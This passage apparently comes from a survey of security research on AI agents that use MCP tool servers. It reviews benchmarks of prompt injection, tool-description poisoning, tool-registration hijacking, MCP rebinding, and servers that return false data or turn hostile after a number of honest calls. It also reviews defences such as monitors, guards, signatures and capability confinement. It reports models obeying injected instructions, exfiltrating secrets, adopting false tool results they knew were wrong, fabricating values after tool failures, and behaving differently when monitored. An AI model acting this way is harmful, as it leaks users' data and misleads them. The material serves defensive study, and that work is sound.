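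Set-ups with similar averages can still produce very different rates for a particular model. Across the nine such set-ups, the median model's rate varied by 10.2 percentage points, but Llama 4 Maverick's varied by 36.5. A developer who has already chosen a model therefore has reason to test it in the framework they plan to use.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. In 26 of the 45 scenarios, the attack was in a tool description, because every framework passes these descriptions on and earlier research gave the most examples of such attacks. These attacks succeeded in 27.2% of runs and produced 69% of all successes. Attacks on how the agent fills in a tool's parameters succeeded more often, in 51.9% of runs, while instructions hidden in invisible characters never worked in 209 runs. If each of the 14 classes of attack had equal weight, the average would fall from 22.9%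 to about 18%.

The result is stable for this mix. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of individual results were the same. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

### COPEX and attacks the model can't see

In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach to Dynatrace, keeping the agent software fixed and changing only the model. They attacked every part of the system, including parts the model has no access to. Because the model chooses its next action from its context alone, better training can't help it detect an attack that changes something outside that context.

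The benchmark has 25 types of attack, each with five variants. The researchers ran every variant three times on nine models, for a total of 3,375 trials. The attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, ranging from 44.3% on Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% on Grok 4.3.

| Where the attack enters | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's task or files the model reads | 58.3% |
| The client software | 67.7% |
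| The server and its tools | 62.5% |
| The network connection | 71.4% |

Two attacks succeeded in every trial. One, called MCP rebinding, redirects the client's connection to a different machine, and the model receives no sign of the change. The other exploits flaws in the client's own code, as JFrog did with mcp-remote. Both would presumably succeed against any future model until someone fixed the client or the network.

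Claude Opus 4.7, the most resistant model tested, never obeyed malicious instructions in files, but it failed every time a malicious server impersonated a legitimate one. Birhan and colleagues therefore advise against ranking models by a single number.

The names of the attacks can also mislead. COPEX uses "tool poisoning" to mean fabricating validation results, which succeeded in 26.7% of trials. Two of its other attacks are closer to the usual meaning of the term because they work through tool descriptions. One changes the values the agent passes to a tool and succeeded in 43.0% of trials. The other adds unnecessary calls before the one the user needs and succeeded in 51.9%.

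### Why the two averages differ

COPEX's average success rate is nearly three times Dynatrace's. Dynatrace included newer Claude models with very low rates, which explains some of the difference. But the choice of models can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5, the only model in both studies, had a success rate of 12.4% in Dynatrace's test and 67.5% in COPEX.

Two attacks succeeded every time, but they explain little of the difference, since the COPEX average would still be about 61% without them. More of it probably comes from attacks that give the model nothing obvious to refuse. A look-alike server succeeded in 94.8% of trials, and a server that returned more data than the task required succeeded in 92.6%. Dynatrace's scenarios mostly depend on the model carrying out an instruction, which a well-trained model can refuse.

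Measured success rates also depend on how trials are scored. Dynatrace looked for specific evidence, such as the decoy's address or the planted secret. Birhan and colleagues used similar checks for ten types of attack, but for the other fifteen they relied mainly on another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to read the record of each trial and judge whether the attack succeeded. When they scored six attacks both ways, the average success rate was 76.7% with fixed checks and 83.3% with a model as judge.

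The choice of judge also changed some results considerably. When GPT-5.5 rejudged the same trials, it agreed with Haiku 84.2% of the time. But for the small model Llama 3.2, the success rate was 74.1% according to Haiku and 50.5% according to GPT-5.5.

Some of the judge's criteria are open to question. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to list a server's tools three times and report any change, and the server adds dangerous tools to the third list. The attack counts as successful if the dangerous tools appear in the output and expand what the server can do. The server causes both by itself, so an agent that did exactly what the user asked could count as compromised, unless the judge decided that it had treated the change as suspicious.

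In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report a serious scoring problem in their own earlier experiment, which gave four small open models either clean or poisoned descriptions of a set of tools. Attacks seemed to succeed only with the poisoned text, but the scoring program had access to a label showing which text the model had received. If an agent used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, the program could record a normal result with clean text and a successful attack with poisoned text.

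When the researchers scored the runs again without the label, 58 of the 70 results marked as an attack or attempted hijack were harmless, authorised work. They confirmed three cases in which an agent sent protected data to an unauthorised destination, and one in which it forwarded harmless text. The original 10,200 records came from only 180 different requests. The settings made each model give the same answer every time, so repeating a request added no evidence.

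They propose a simple test for any scoring method. Let *B* be what the agent did, let *T*<sub>0</sub> and *T*<sub>1</sub> be the labels for clean and poisoned text, and let *f* be the scoring method. Then the score should satisfy

*f*(*B*, *T*<sub>0</sub>) = *f*(*B*, *T*<sub>1</sub>)

If changing only the label changes the score, the method isn't measuring behaviour. A method can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it has a poor definition of what the user authorised.

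Ahmed and Abbas examined only their own experiment, but the same concern applies to others. Most of Dynatrace's evidence holds up well, since an agent would have no reason to contact the decoy without an attack. The 290 file reads are weaker evidence. In COPEX, the judging model receives a description of the attack along with the record of the trial. A judge without that description might reach different verdicts, though this doesn't prove that COPEX's verdicts are biased.

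Dynatrace's 22.9% average mostly measures how often models act on malicious text in tool metadata, while COPEX's 64.4% average measures how often a wide range of attacks gets past an otherwise undefended system. Neither is an estimate of how often real agents suffer a successful attack.

### Attacks on tool registration

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separates the attacks that better models can resist from those they can't. It studies WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent. The attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component, and uses it to change the site's tools. The paper tests this on four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update, and counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the malicious tool and data from the task reaches the attacker.

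In some of the attacks, the script replaced a legitimate tool with a malicious one of the same name, or registered the name before the site could. Other attacks left the legitimate tools in place and added a malicious one whose description presented it as a normal step in the task.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
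| Register the name first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading description | 72% | 75% | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| Instruction in a very long description | 72% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 72% |

Newer models did no better against the registration attacks, except for Gemini's 82% in one case. This is expected because the agent sees a tool with the right name and has no record of who registered it. Misleading descriptions worked about half as often on the newer generation of Claude as on the older one. On the newer generation of GPT, the ordinary description worked slightly more often and the long one half as often.

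Users would probably notice the registration attacks sooner than the description attacks. The agent completed the original task in only 17% to 18% of runs with registration attacks, because the malicious tool usually stopped the work at the first step. With the description attacks, it completed more than 80% of tasks, so the user would get the expected result while the attacker got the data.

The study also tested a malicious tool with a neutral description and a false read-only hint, which succeeded in 87% of runs. But the tool's name also suggested an official logging step, and in another test a differently named tool with a read-only hint succeeded in only 6% of runs. The hint may add to the effect of a convincing name, but these results don't show that it can mislead a model by itself.

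Two simple defences reduced every success rate in the table to zero. One tied each tool's name to the origin that registered it and rejected the same name from another origin. The other limited what data a third party's tool could receive. Agents still called the targeted tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer can prevent data theft without stopping the model from being misled.

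The zeros should be confirmed in a real browser, because the researchers used a stand-in for Chrome's version of WebMCP and simulated the origin check in their own software. It is also unclear how a rule that protects the first registration would stop a script that registers first, unless the software already has a record of which origin should own the name.

### Screening what the model reads

Several of these studies also tested software that looks for attacks before they can affect the model. The simplest, Dynatrace's pattern scanner, caught 20 of the 45 scenarios. Its search for instruction-like wording caught all 20. Its other two checks, for encoded text and unusual length, caught nothing further and added three of the nine false alarms.

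Birhan and colleagues used a language model as a guard, with no access to tools. It could check the user's task, the text from servers, or both. They tested it with eight types of attack and four models:

| What the guard checked | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.6% |
| The user's task | 50.6% |
| Tool descriptions, schemas and responses | 53.8% |
| Both | 41.2% |

Checking the user's task helped slightly more than checking the servers' text. This is odd because the user should be innocent in a test of hostile servers. It suggests that some of the benchmark's tasks themselves looked suspicious, which would make the guard's job easier than in practice. The third row is therefore a better guide to cases where the user is honest and the server is hostile.

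The guard would also miss later changes to tool descriptions, because it checked them only when the server first registered them. It checked a response only after the tool had run, when the server might already have done damage. MCP rebinding succeeded every time, regardless of what the guard checked. The success rate doesn't measure how many harmless tasks such a guard would block, which Dynatrace estimated for its scanner.

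In MCP Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues tested a small classifier trained to recognise risky interactions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 56.50% to 48.91%. The average score combining the two measures rose by just over one percentage point. For GPT-5, the strongest agent, that score fell from 52.99% to 46.73%.

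Another approach is to warn the model instead of blocking the text. *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026) tested this with an ordinary request that led the agent towards a malicious tool that an attacker had installed. The agent engaged with the tool in 90.6% of runs. This fell to 9.4% when a label told the model to inspect the tool's code first and not to call the tool if it couldn't. But when the attacker had also planted a false memory that the user trusted the tool, the rate rose to 61.7%. A second notice that the memory was unverified reduced it to 4.4%.

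The label's content mattered, since a meaningless label of the same length had almost no effect. But the label's central rule is hard to apply to remote servers. An agent usually can't read their code, so it would have to refuse legitimate remote tools too. Han presents such labels as a supplement to permissions and isolation.

Asking a model to review its own actions did little. Birhan and colleagues had four models reflect on the run so far before each new step, and the average attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 81.7%. Over four repetitions, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently.

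### What developers report about newer models

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks understate what an attacker can achieve by adapting to the model's responses. To account for this, some of the tests that developers report in *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks, repeat or adapt the attack.

According to VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. How often a model resists attacks in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how often it will in another. Lee and colleagues' misleading descriptions, for instance, succeeded against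 the same model in 38% of runs.

Later cards report better resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to a summary of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. The low rate Dynatrace found for Sonnet 5 is consistent with this, although in four runs the model recognised the attack and still complied.

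TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures for its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Direct attacks, which come from the user, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol when made by OpenAI's automated attacker. Indirect attacks, which can arrive through web pages, code repositories or tool responses, succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The indirect rates are the relevant ones for an agent that connects to outside servers. They are low per attempt, but an agent may read hundreds of tool responses in one session.

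These percentages come from each developer's own attacks and test environments, so they don't allow a fair comparison between companies. The outside experiments lag behind new releases. None tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, the subjects of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September 2026. Poisoned descriptions and responses may well succeed less often against newer models, but there is much less reason to expect this for attacks on tool registration or the network connection, where the model has nothing to detect.

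## Experiments with servers that return false data or turn hostile later

Most of the attacks in the experiments above needed a model to carry out an instruction. A server can also do harm by giving a wrong answer. If a user asks whether a kettle has a safety recall, the server can falsely answer "no", leave the recall out of an otherwise accurate report, or return the record of a different kettle. The agent then reasons correctly from what it has read and recommends the kettle.

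### False data without instructions

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two messages that a ticket website might show to an agent. Both offer a ticket for £100. One also tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other also promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A detector can find the instruction in the first message. The refund offer is harmful only if it is false, and its wording gives no sign of that.

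Defences that review an agent's actions can also fail when the data is false. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes a user who wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant rated 3.9 can edit its own descriptive tags. When it added an instruction to order there, a model reviewing the agent's actions blocked the order. When it instead added a false platform rating of 4.9, the model approved the order because it appeared to match the user's request.

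PIPES deals with this by recording who controls each part of a response and what that part should contain. A restaurant's tags may describe its food but may not set its rating, so PIPES removes any claim about the rating from the tags. Against an attacker who adapted to each defence, this reduced the attacker's average success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for the open model Gemma 4 31B. However, PIPES doesn't check whether a claim is true. It can protect an agent when an honest server relays a third party's false claims, but a hostile server also controls the rating field and can put a false rating there.

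Current models often accept false results even when they have the knowledge to recognise them as false. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and replaced the tools' correct results with plausible wrong ones. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with a second model that summarised documents, and 35.5% with a program that ran calculations.

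An agent has little choice but to accept search results about something it doesn't know, so the researchers also looked at questions that the models had answered correctly without tools. False search results changed 56.4% of those answers. For example, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth when they had no tools, but several named the monkey Albert II after receiving false search results. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the models adopted about half of the false search results.

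Some models detected the problem but still gave the wrong answer. One version of Qwen3 mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 96.0% of the calculation runs in which it then reported the false number. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

### A server that turns after a number of calls

Suppose a small shop's agent checks a supplier's stock-level service before it places orders. The service answers ten queries accurately. On the eleventh, it reports that a kettle is out of stock when there are forty in the warehouse, so the agent buys from a more expensive supplier. In the model by Rostamzadeh and colleagues described earlier, *N* is the call at which a server turns hostile, so this service has *N* = 11. The researchers cite postmark-mcp and the Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136 as real cases in which trust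 continued after good behaviour ended.

Their benchmark, TrustShiftProbe, has 360 tasks in four domains: repository management, financial analysis, browser automation and navigation. It includes nine kinds of altered response in three families, with ten tasks for each kind in each domain. The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent received an altered response. An attack succeeded if the agent adopted the false value in its final answer, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation.

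The researchers also tested SHIELD, a monitor that blocks responses unlike a server's earlier ones. The table gives average attack success rates across six models.

| Family | What the server does | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Returns nothing useful | 99% | 99% |
| Missing content | Cuts the response short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Missing content | Removes notes on how to handle the data | 91% | 43% |
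| Missing content | Returns restricted data without its restrictions | 94% | 40% |
| False content | Reports on a different item | 91% | 74% |
| False content | Reverses the answer | 88% | 38% |
| False content | Shifts values gradually over several calls | 77% | 41% |
| Widened scope | Tries to reach secrets outside the task in one step | 9% | 7% |
| Widened scope | Gathers data from other tools in small pieces | 24% | 12% |

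(The first two rows and the last two are simple averages of the six models' rates.)

With each kind of attack weighted equally, attacks that left out content succeeded about 84% of the time without SHIELD, those that supplied false content 85% and those that widened scope 16%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to training, since developers teach models to resist suspicious commands but not to doubt ordinary data. They conclude that the main danger is quiet sabotage of the user's work rather than a hijacked agent. Private data is also at risk. In two of the missing-content attacks, the server removes the notes or restrictions that would have kept the agent from passing on sensitive material, so the agent can leak it without being told to.

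The differences between models were much smaller:

| Model | Without SHIELD | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2% | 40.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.9% | 48.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 41.0% |
| All | 69.5% | 42.7% |

In Dynatrace's test of poisoned tool metadata, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 1.5% of the time. That test differs in many ways from the experiment with false data, but the large gap between their results suggests that resistance to injected instructions gives little protection against false data.

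Rostamzadeh and colleagues also argue that the honest phase makes the agent less suspicious, and that a model would refuse the same manipulation far more readily on the first call. They didn't compare different values of *N* or run the tasks with a server that was hostile from the start, so they didn't test this. Other evidence suggests otherwise. The false results in Yang and colleagues' experiment followed no honest phase. In Tao and Yin (2026), *When Tools Silently Lie*, software altered the first suitable result that a data-analysis agent received, and the share of tasks that GPT-based agents completed correctly fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. A hostile server may therefore gain little persuasive power by waiting, though waiting does let it appear honest when somebody tests it before approval.

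A server could also wait for a particular kind of request instead of a set number of calls. The stock service might be accurate until someone asks about a large order. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test episodes in which a tool turns harmful only when the agent's final action meets a hidden condition. They trained models to judge that action from the record of three earlier test calls. The best model let through 4.2% of harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of safe ones, but it performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task. It relied partly on inconsistencies in the test calls, which would be absent if a tool behaved perfectly until triggered.

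### How SHIELD works and what it misses

SHIELD reads each response before the agent does. It has no access to the correct answer, so it learns from the honest phase what the server's responses normally look like. It then applies three checks:

1. A quick scan looks for suspicious field names, empty results where earlier ones had content, and responses that omit the requested item.
2. A statistical check compares numbers, fields, record counts and timing with the earlier responses. A number is suspicious if it lies far outside the range of the earlier ones.
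3. A language model compares the response with an honest example, the user's goal and the item requested.

If a warning is serious enough, SHIELD blocks the response and gives the agent an error message instead. The main results use warnings from the first two checks, which take milliseconds and don't require a language model.

In the stock example, the eleventh response has the same fields as the first ten, and its quantity of zero is normal for a product that sells out, so it looks just like a true report. SHIELD works better when an attack changes the shape of the data, which is why it more than halved the success rate of attacks that removed handling notes.

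When a server reports on a different item, the substitution is hard to detect because the data is genuine. If the agent asks about one kettle and receives the real stock level of another under the first kettle's name, every value is plausible and consistent with the rest. Returning nothing is easy to detect, but no monitor can supply data that the server never sent, so SHIELD can only flag a failure that would otherwise go unreported.

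Explicit failure signals still help agents avoid making things up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents make up a value or a reason for not having one in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure. Adding a sentence naming a failure state to the prompt reduced the rate about tenfold.

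SHIELD's results also varied by domain. It reduced the success rate from 70.6% to 26.8% in browser automation, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in repository management. Rostamzadeh and colleagues explain that repository responses are long and have many fields, so normal responses vary more and alterations are easier to hide.

A stricter monitor would catch more attacks but also block more honest responses. SHIELD already raised false alarms on 7.7% of honest calls. If these alarms were independent, a session of 15 honest calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

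SHIELD also needs a period of honest responses to form a good baseline, so a server that is hostile from the first call corrupts the baseline. A server that changes its answers slowly enough could keep each step below the threshold. Because SHIELD examines only responses, it would have missed the theft by postmark-mcp, whose responses stayed normal.

### What the agent could check

The easiest precaution is to instruct the agent to be careful. When Yang and colleagues prompted six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of false search results that the models adopted fell from 75.4% to 70.0%, and the share of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. Accuracy hardly changed when the tools returned correct results, so the instruction is worth including, but it prevents only a minority of these errors.

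The agent could also repeat the query. In Tao and Yin's experiment, an ordinary second attempt helped considerably when the software had altered only one result. When it kept altering results, agents sometimes checked and still adopted the wrong answer. Repeating the stock query takes one call, but it would reveal the error only if the service reversed a single answer and then returned correct answers again.

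Checking values against a *plausibility range* takes almost no effort. The shop could reject negative quantities or any above a million, but it would still accept a false report of zero stock, because zero is a plausible level. A warning whenever a product unexpectedly sold out would catch the false report, but it would also flag every real unexpected sell-out. Tao and Yin give an example that no range can catch, in which a tool returns the right revenue figure, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store.

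A second source is the most effective check if the attacker doesn't control it. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code assigned to an item and planted a false record. In two runs of 24 trials with no way to check, the model adopted the false code 14 times in one run and 7 times in the other. In a separate experiment with a checking tool, it used the tool and answered correctly in all 144 trials. But the prompt included an invitation to use the tool, and the tool was always right.

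Real second sources are less reliable. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models that investigated cyberattacks with four detectors, one of which was corrupted. Checking the detectors' claims against evidence they couldn't influence recovered most of the lost accuracy, but when that evidence was noisy, its errors carried over into the results. For a second source, the shop would have to pay for another service or phone the warehouse, and there may be no independent record of a supplier's stock.

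Rejecting a suspicious answer helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) with questions that required several searches. Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, scored 44.8 out of 100 with accurate results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with persistently misleading ones. It would have done better to ignore the misleading tool and rely on its own knowledge, but still only about half as well as with accurate results. When accurate results followed an early misleading one, the score recovered to 39.1.

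A *signed record* carries a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. If the warehouse signed each stock record, a separate service that passed the records on could not alter a quantity unnoticed. The service could still withhold a record or supply an old one, so the agent's software would have to check dates as well as signatures. If the warehouse's own system is hostile, it can sign a false record. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a software signature proves who published the code but doesn't show what the code does. Signing also requires the data's owner to cooperate and the client to know which keys to trust.

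Another approach is to record how a tool answers test queries when it is approved, then repeat some of them later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbeID* that this reduced the number of tasks affected by false data from 15 of 16 to 9. On one set of tools, 64 test queries were enough to reject every replacement that the queries could expose, but two altered tools always passed because no test query reached the part that had changed.

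A change in a tool's answers doesn't prove that its server is hostile. Chen and colleagues monitored 59 tools on real MCP servers for eleven weeks, and seven began to give different answers even though their version numbers stayed the same. Checking for such changes is also unsuitable for stock levels, which are supposed to change.

Checking every claim would make an agent slow and expensive, so Schlichtkrull proposes checking the most important claims first. The shop's agent might accept most stock reports and consult a second source only before paying much more to buy elsewhere.

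### When the attacker controls several sources

A second source offers less protection if the attacker can influence that one too. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* using Potemkin, software that sits between an agent and its tools and changes what the tools return. Potemkin gives the agent a false picture of its surroundings rather than commands, and the agent has no outside source to check that picture against.

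In one set of experiments, agents used ten retrieved passages, sometimes including false ones, to judge whether claims were true. Across five models, 7.9% of definite verdicts were wrong with no false passages, 40.2% with one, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. An attacker can therefore mislead agents without controlling most of the results. False passages written in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often than those that were formal and academic or openly uncertain.

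The other experiments used a network of academic papers. Potemkin added fake papers that cited each other in a loop, so an agent that followed the references could waste its limited steps. This attack works even if the agent believes nothing in the fake papers. Agents entered the traps in 59.1% of runs, and those that did spent more than half their steps on fake papers.

Llama 3 used the tools enough to encounter a trap in only 8 of 450 runs, and it fell into the trap in 7 of those 8. Its entry rate of 5.6% made it seem the most resistant.

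The main study covers more than 11,000 runs, mostly on models from 2024. The researchers repeated parts of it on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When half of the passages were false, the newer models gave wrong verdicts 42.5% of the time on average, a lower rate than in the main study, but they still entered 72.7% of the traps.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of resistance are independent, and even that resistance to one attack often makes an agent more vulnerable to the other. Their results don't support the second claim. In the main study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts and, apart from Llama 3, the lowest rate of trap entry, while Qwen2.5-72B was the worst on both. Still, doing well on one test doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the newer models at judging claims, but it entered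 58.0% of the traps.

### Simulated and single-server tests

TrustShiftProbe connects each agent to one server, so the agent can't check the server's answers against another source. False data probably succeeds more often in this setup than it would against a well-designed agent with several independent services. But a single-server test also leaves out some of the harm, because a real agent might pass the false value to a payment or email tool. TrustShiftProbe's domains all mainly involve retrieving information, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not test irreversible actions such as submitting a transaction.

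The test tasks are also simpler than real work. GPT-4o wrote TrustShiftProbe's tasks and the correct and false values used to score them. Tao and Yin's main tables have at most 12 rows, so an agent can easily inspect the original data. Potemkin uses saved copies of search results and citations, which makes the tests repeatable but leaves out the ordinary changes that make hostile changes harder to spot.

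Simulations can also fail to run the experiment their designers planned. When Ahmed and Abbas audited their own simulated servers, they found that the planned collection of attack texts had never reached the models. Their records also listed different defences, but the models had received identical prompts for each one. None of the defences had been switched on, so a summary of the results could have wrongly presented them as tested.

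None of these benchmarks shows how an attacker would respond to the checks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues leave two such cases to future work: servers that adjust their false answers to stay within SHIELD's baseline, and several hostile servers working together. In the stock example, if the servers worked together, the service the shop's agent consults for confirmation would also report that the kettle is out of stock.

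## Limiting what an agent can do after reading a hostile response

No check on a server's answers catches every false or malicious one, so designers have to expect that some will fool the model. *Capability confinement* limits the damage when that happens. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and software outside the model enforces them, so the limits hold whatever the model has read.

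### Capabilities and ambient authority

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was the capability, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes as an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives the holder the right to use it. Under *ambient authority*, by contrast, a program can use every right its user or account has just by naming a file or service. Tymshare's compiler had ambient authority over its directory, so giving it a file name was enough to make it overwrite the billing records. With capabilities, whoever names a file must also supply the permission to use it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* applies the same principle to AI agents.

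Hardy also writes that under Tymshare's older approach, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and that each new clause tended to open a security hole or break a working program. Hardy's later systems, built on capabilities from the start, were usually smaller than comparable ones. But Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes had the disadvantages of both. Agent developers are mostly in that position, because their agents run on ordinary operating systems and log in to ordinary services.

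The usual alternative is an access control list, which records who may use each resource. *Capability Myths Demolished*, a 2003 paper by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, disputes the common belief that the two approaches are equivalent. It concludes that pure capability systems are much better at avoiding confused deputies and at giving each program only the rights it needs, a principle called *least privilege*.

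An agent connected to several MCP servers is a clear case of ambient authority. *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post from the security company Semgrep, points out that the client accumulates the authority of every server it connects to, which might include access to files, a database and a command shell. Text from any server can trigger any tool, and the client has no way to specify that a request prompted by an email may use only the email tools.

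A language model can't safely hold a capability, because injected text might get it to reveal a secret token. So the software around the model has to hold the permissions and treat each call the model writes as a request. Most defences below do this by checking calls against rules, which approximates a capability system.

The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. This is useful when one agent hands part of a job to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for such handovers, uses capabilities to record who may use a permission, for what purpose, and whether someone has withdrawn it. It treats capabilities as a complement to data labels, which restrict where information may go.

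### One task under two sets of permissions

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews of a kettle and email the summary to a friend, Sam. One review contains an instruction to find private messages in the user's mailbox and send them to the reviewer. Assume the worst case, in which the model obeys.

With ambient authority, the agent is logged in to the user's mail account and can do anything the user can. It searches the mailbox, sends the messages to the reviewer, and then emails Sam the summary.

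In the second version, software uses the user's request to set fixed permissions for the agent before it reads any reviews. The agent may search for reviews of this kettle and send one email, to Sam.

| Call the agent tries to make | Ambient authority | Permissions fixed by the task |
|---|---|---|
| Search for reviews of the kettle | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search the mailbox | Allowed | Blocked |
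| Email the reviewer | Allowed | Blocked |
| Email Sam an accurate summary | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email Sam a summary distorted by the review | Allowed | Allowed |

The theft fails even though the model was fooled. The problem in the last row remains, because no rule about tools and recipients can determine whether a summary is fair.

The result also depends on which party is hostile. If the review server itself is malicious, it might request private data in an extra parameter, as the poisoned calculator did, so the rules have to limit the search to a product name and a number of reviews. If the mail server is malicious, like postmark-mcp, it can copy the message meant for Sam without breaking any rule, because the agent has to give it the message to send.

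### Limits on the machine and the network

The outermost layer of protection works without interpreting the agent's task. An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and programs the agent's commands can reach, and network rules restrict which machines they can contact. A sandbox would help against something like the disguised program in the Friendly Fire attack, but it does little when the agent's tools are supposed to make web requests.

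*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows why those requests need their own limits. A user asked an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent's software loaded the page's text, title and description into the context, which also held a secret. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an attacker. The attacker received a request in 88.1% of 480 runs with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked harmless. The agent made no such requests in 120 runs with clean pages.

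The researchers then compared defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted data | 100% |
| A warning in the system prompt | 66.7% |
| Tags and warning together | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains | 0% |

With the list of domains in place, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt.

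Filters that looked for secrets in outgoing requests also prevented every leak, but those results are harder to interpret because the model attempted far fewer requests when the filters were on, even though they acted only after it had written a request. The researchers suggest that the model avoided suspicious values when it was monitored, but they don't describe telling it about the monitoring. A filter that examines one request at a time can also miss a secret that the agent sends in pieces.

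The test made the attack easier because the secret was in plain view and the model was weak. It also made the attack easier to block, since the attacker's address was obviously not on the list of permitted domains. Lan and colleagues note that real attackers might use a listed site that has been compromised or one that redirects visitors elsewhere. In the kettle example, the mail service would have to be on the list, so a network rule alone couldn't stop the agent from emailing the reviewer.

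The study assumes a hostile web page and honest tools. If a tool server is hostile, a list of permitted domains still helps by stopping the agent from contacting a third machine. But the user has to permit the hostile server's own address to use it, and that server receives anything the agent includes in a call to it.

### Credentials that cover less

Developers can also give the agent credentials with fewer permissions. An agent that only sends mail doesn't need a login that can read it. The payment company Stripe, for example, offers restricted keys, and its toolkit for agents lets developers choose which actions to make available.

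Such limits are often too coarse, as Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found in an audit of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit. All three let the developer decide which tools the agent can see. By default, however, none checks whether a particular call is acceptable, given its actual values. A refund tool meant for customers will also send money to an attacker's account if the model supplies a correctly formatted account number. (The "capability gates" in the title are lists of available tools, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

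In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked the same call. ScopeGate allows a call only if the tool is on an approved list, restricted values such as account numbers are on their own approved lists, any amount is below a ceiling, and a call with side effects carries a key that prevents accidental repeats. None of 48 prepared attempts to get around it succeeded, nor did any of 29 unauthorised calls by a model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals.

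ScopeGate assumes an attacker who controls content but not the tools' code. It also requires that no part of the rules come from a model, directly or indirectly. If the model that reads hostile text could also choose the permitted accounts, the same text could corrupt both the tool call and the rules used to check it.

### Credentials for whoever registered a tool

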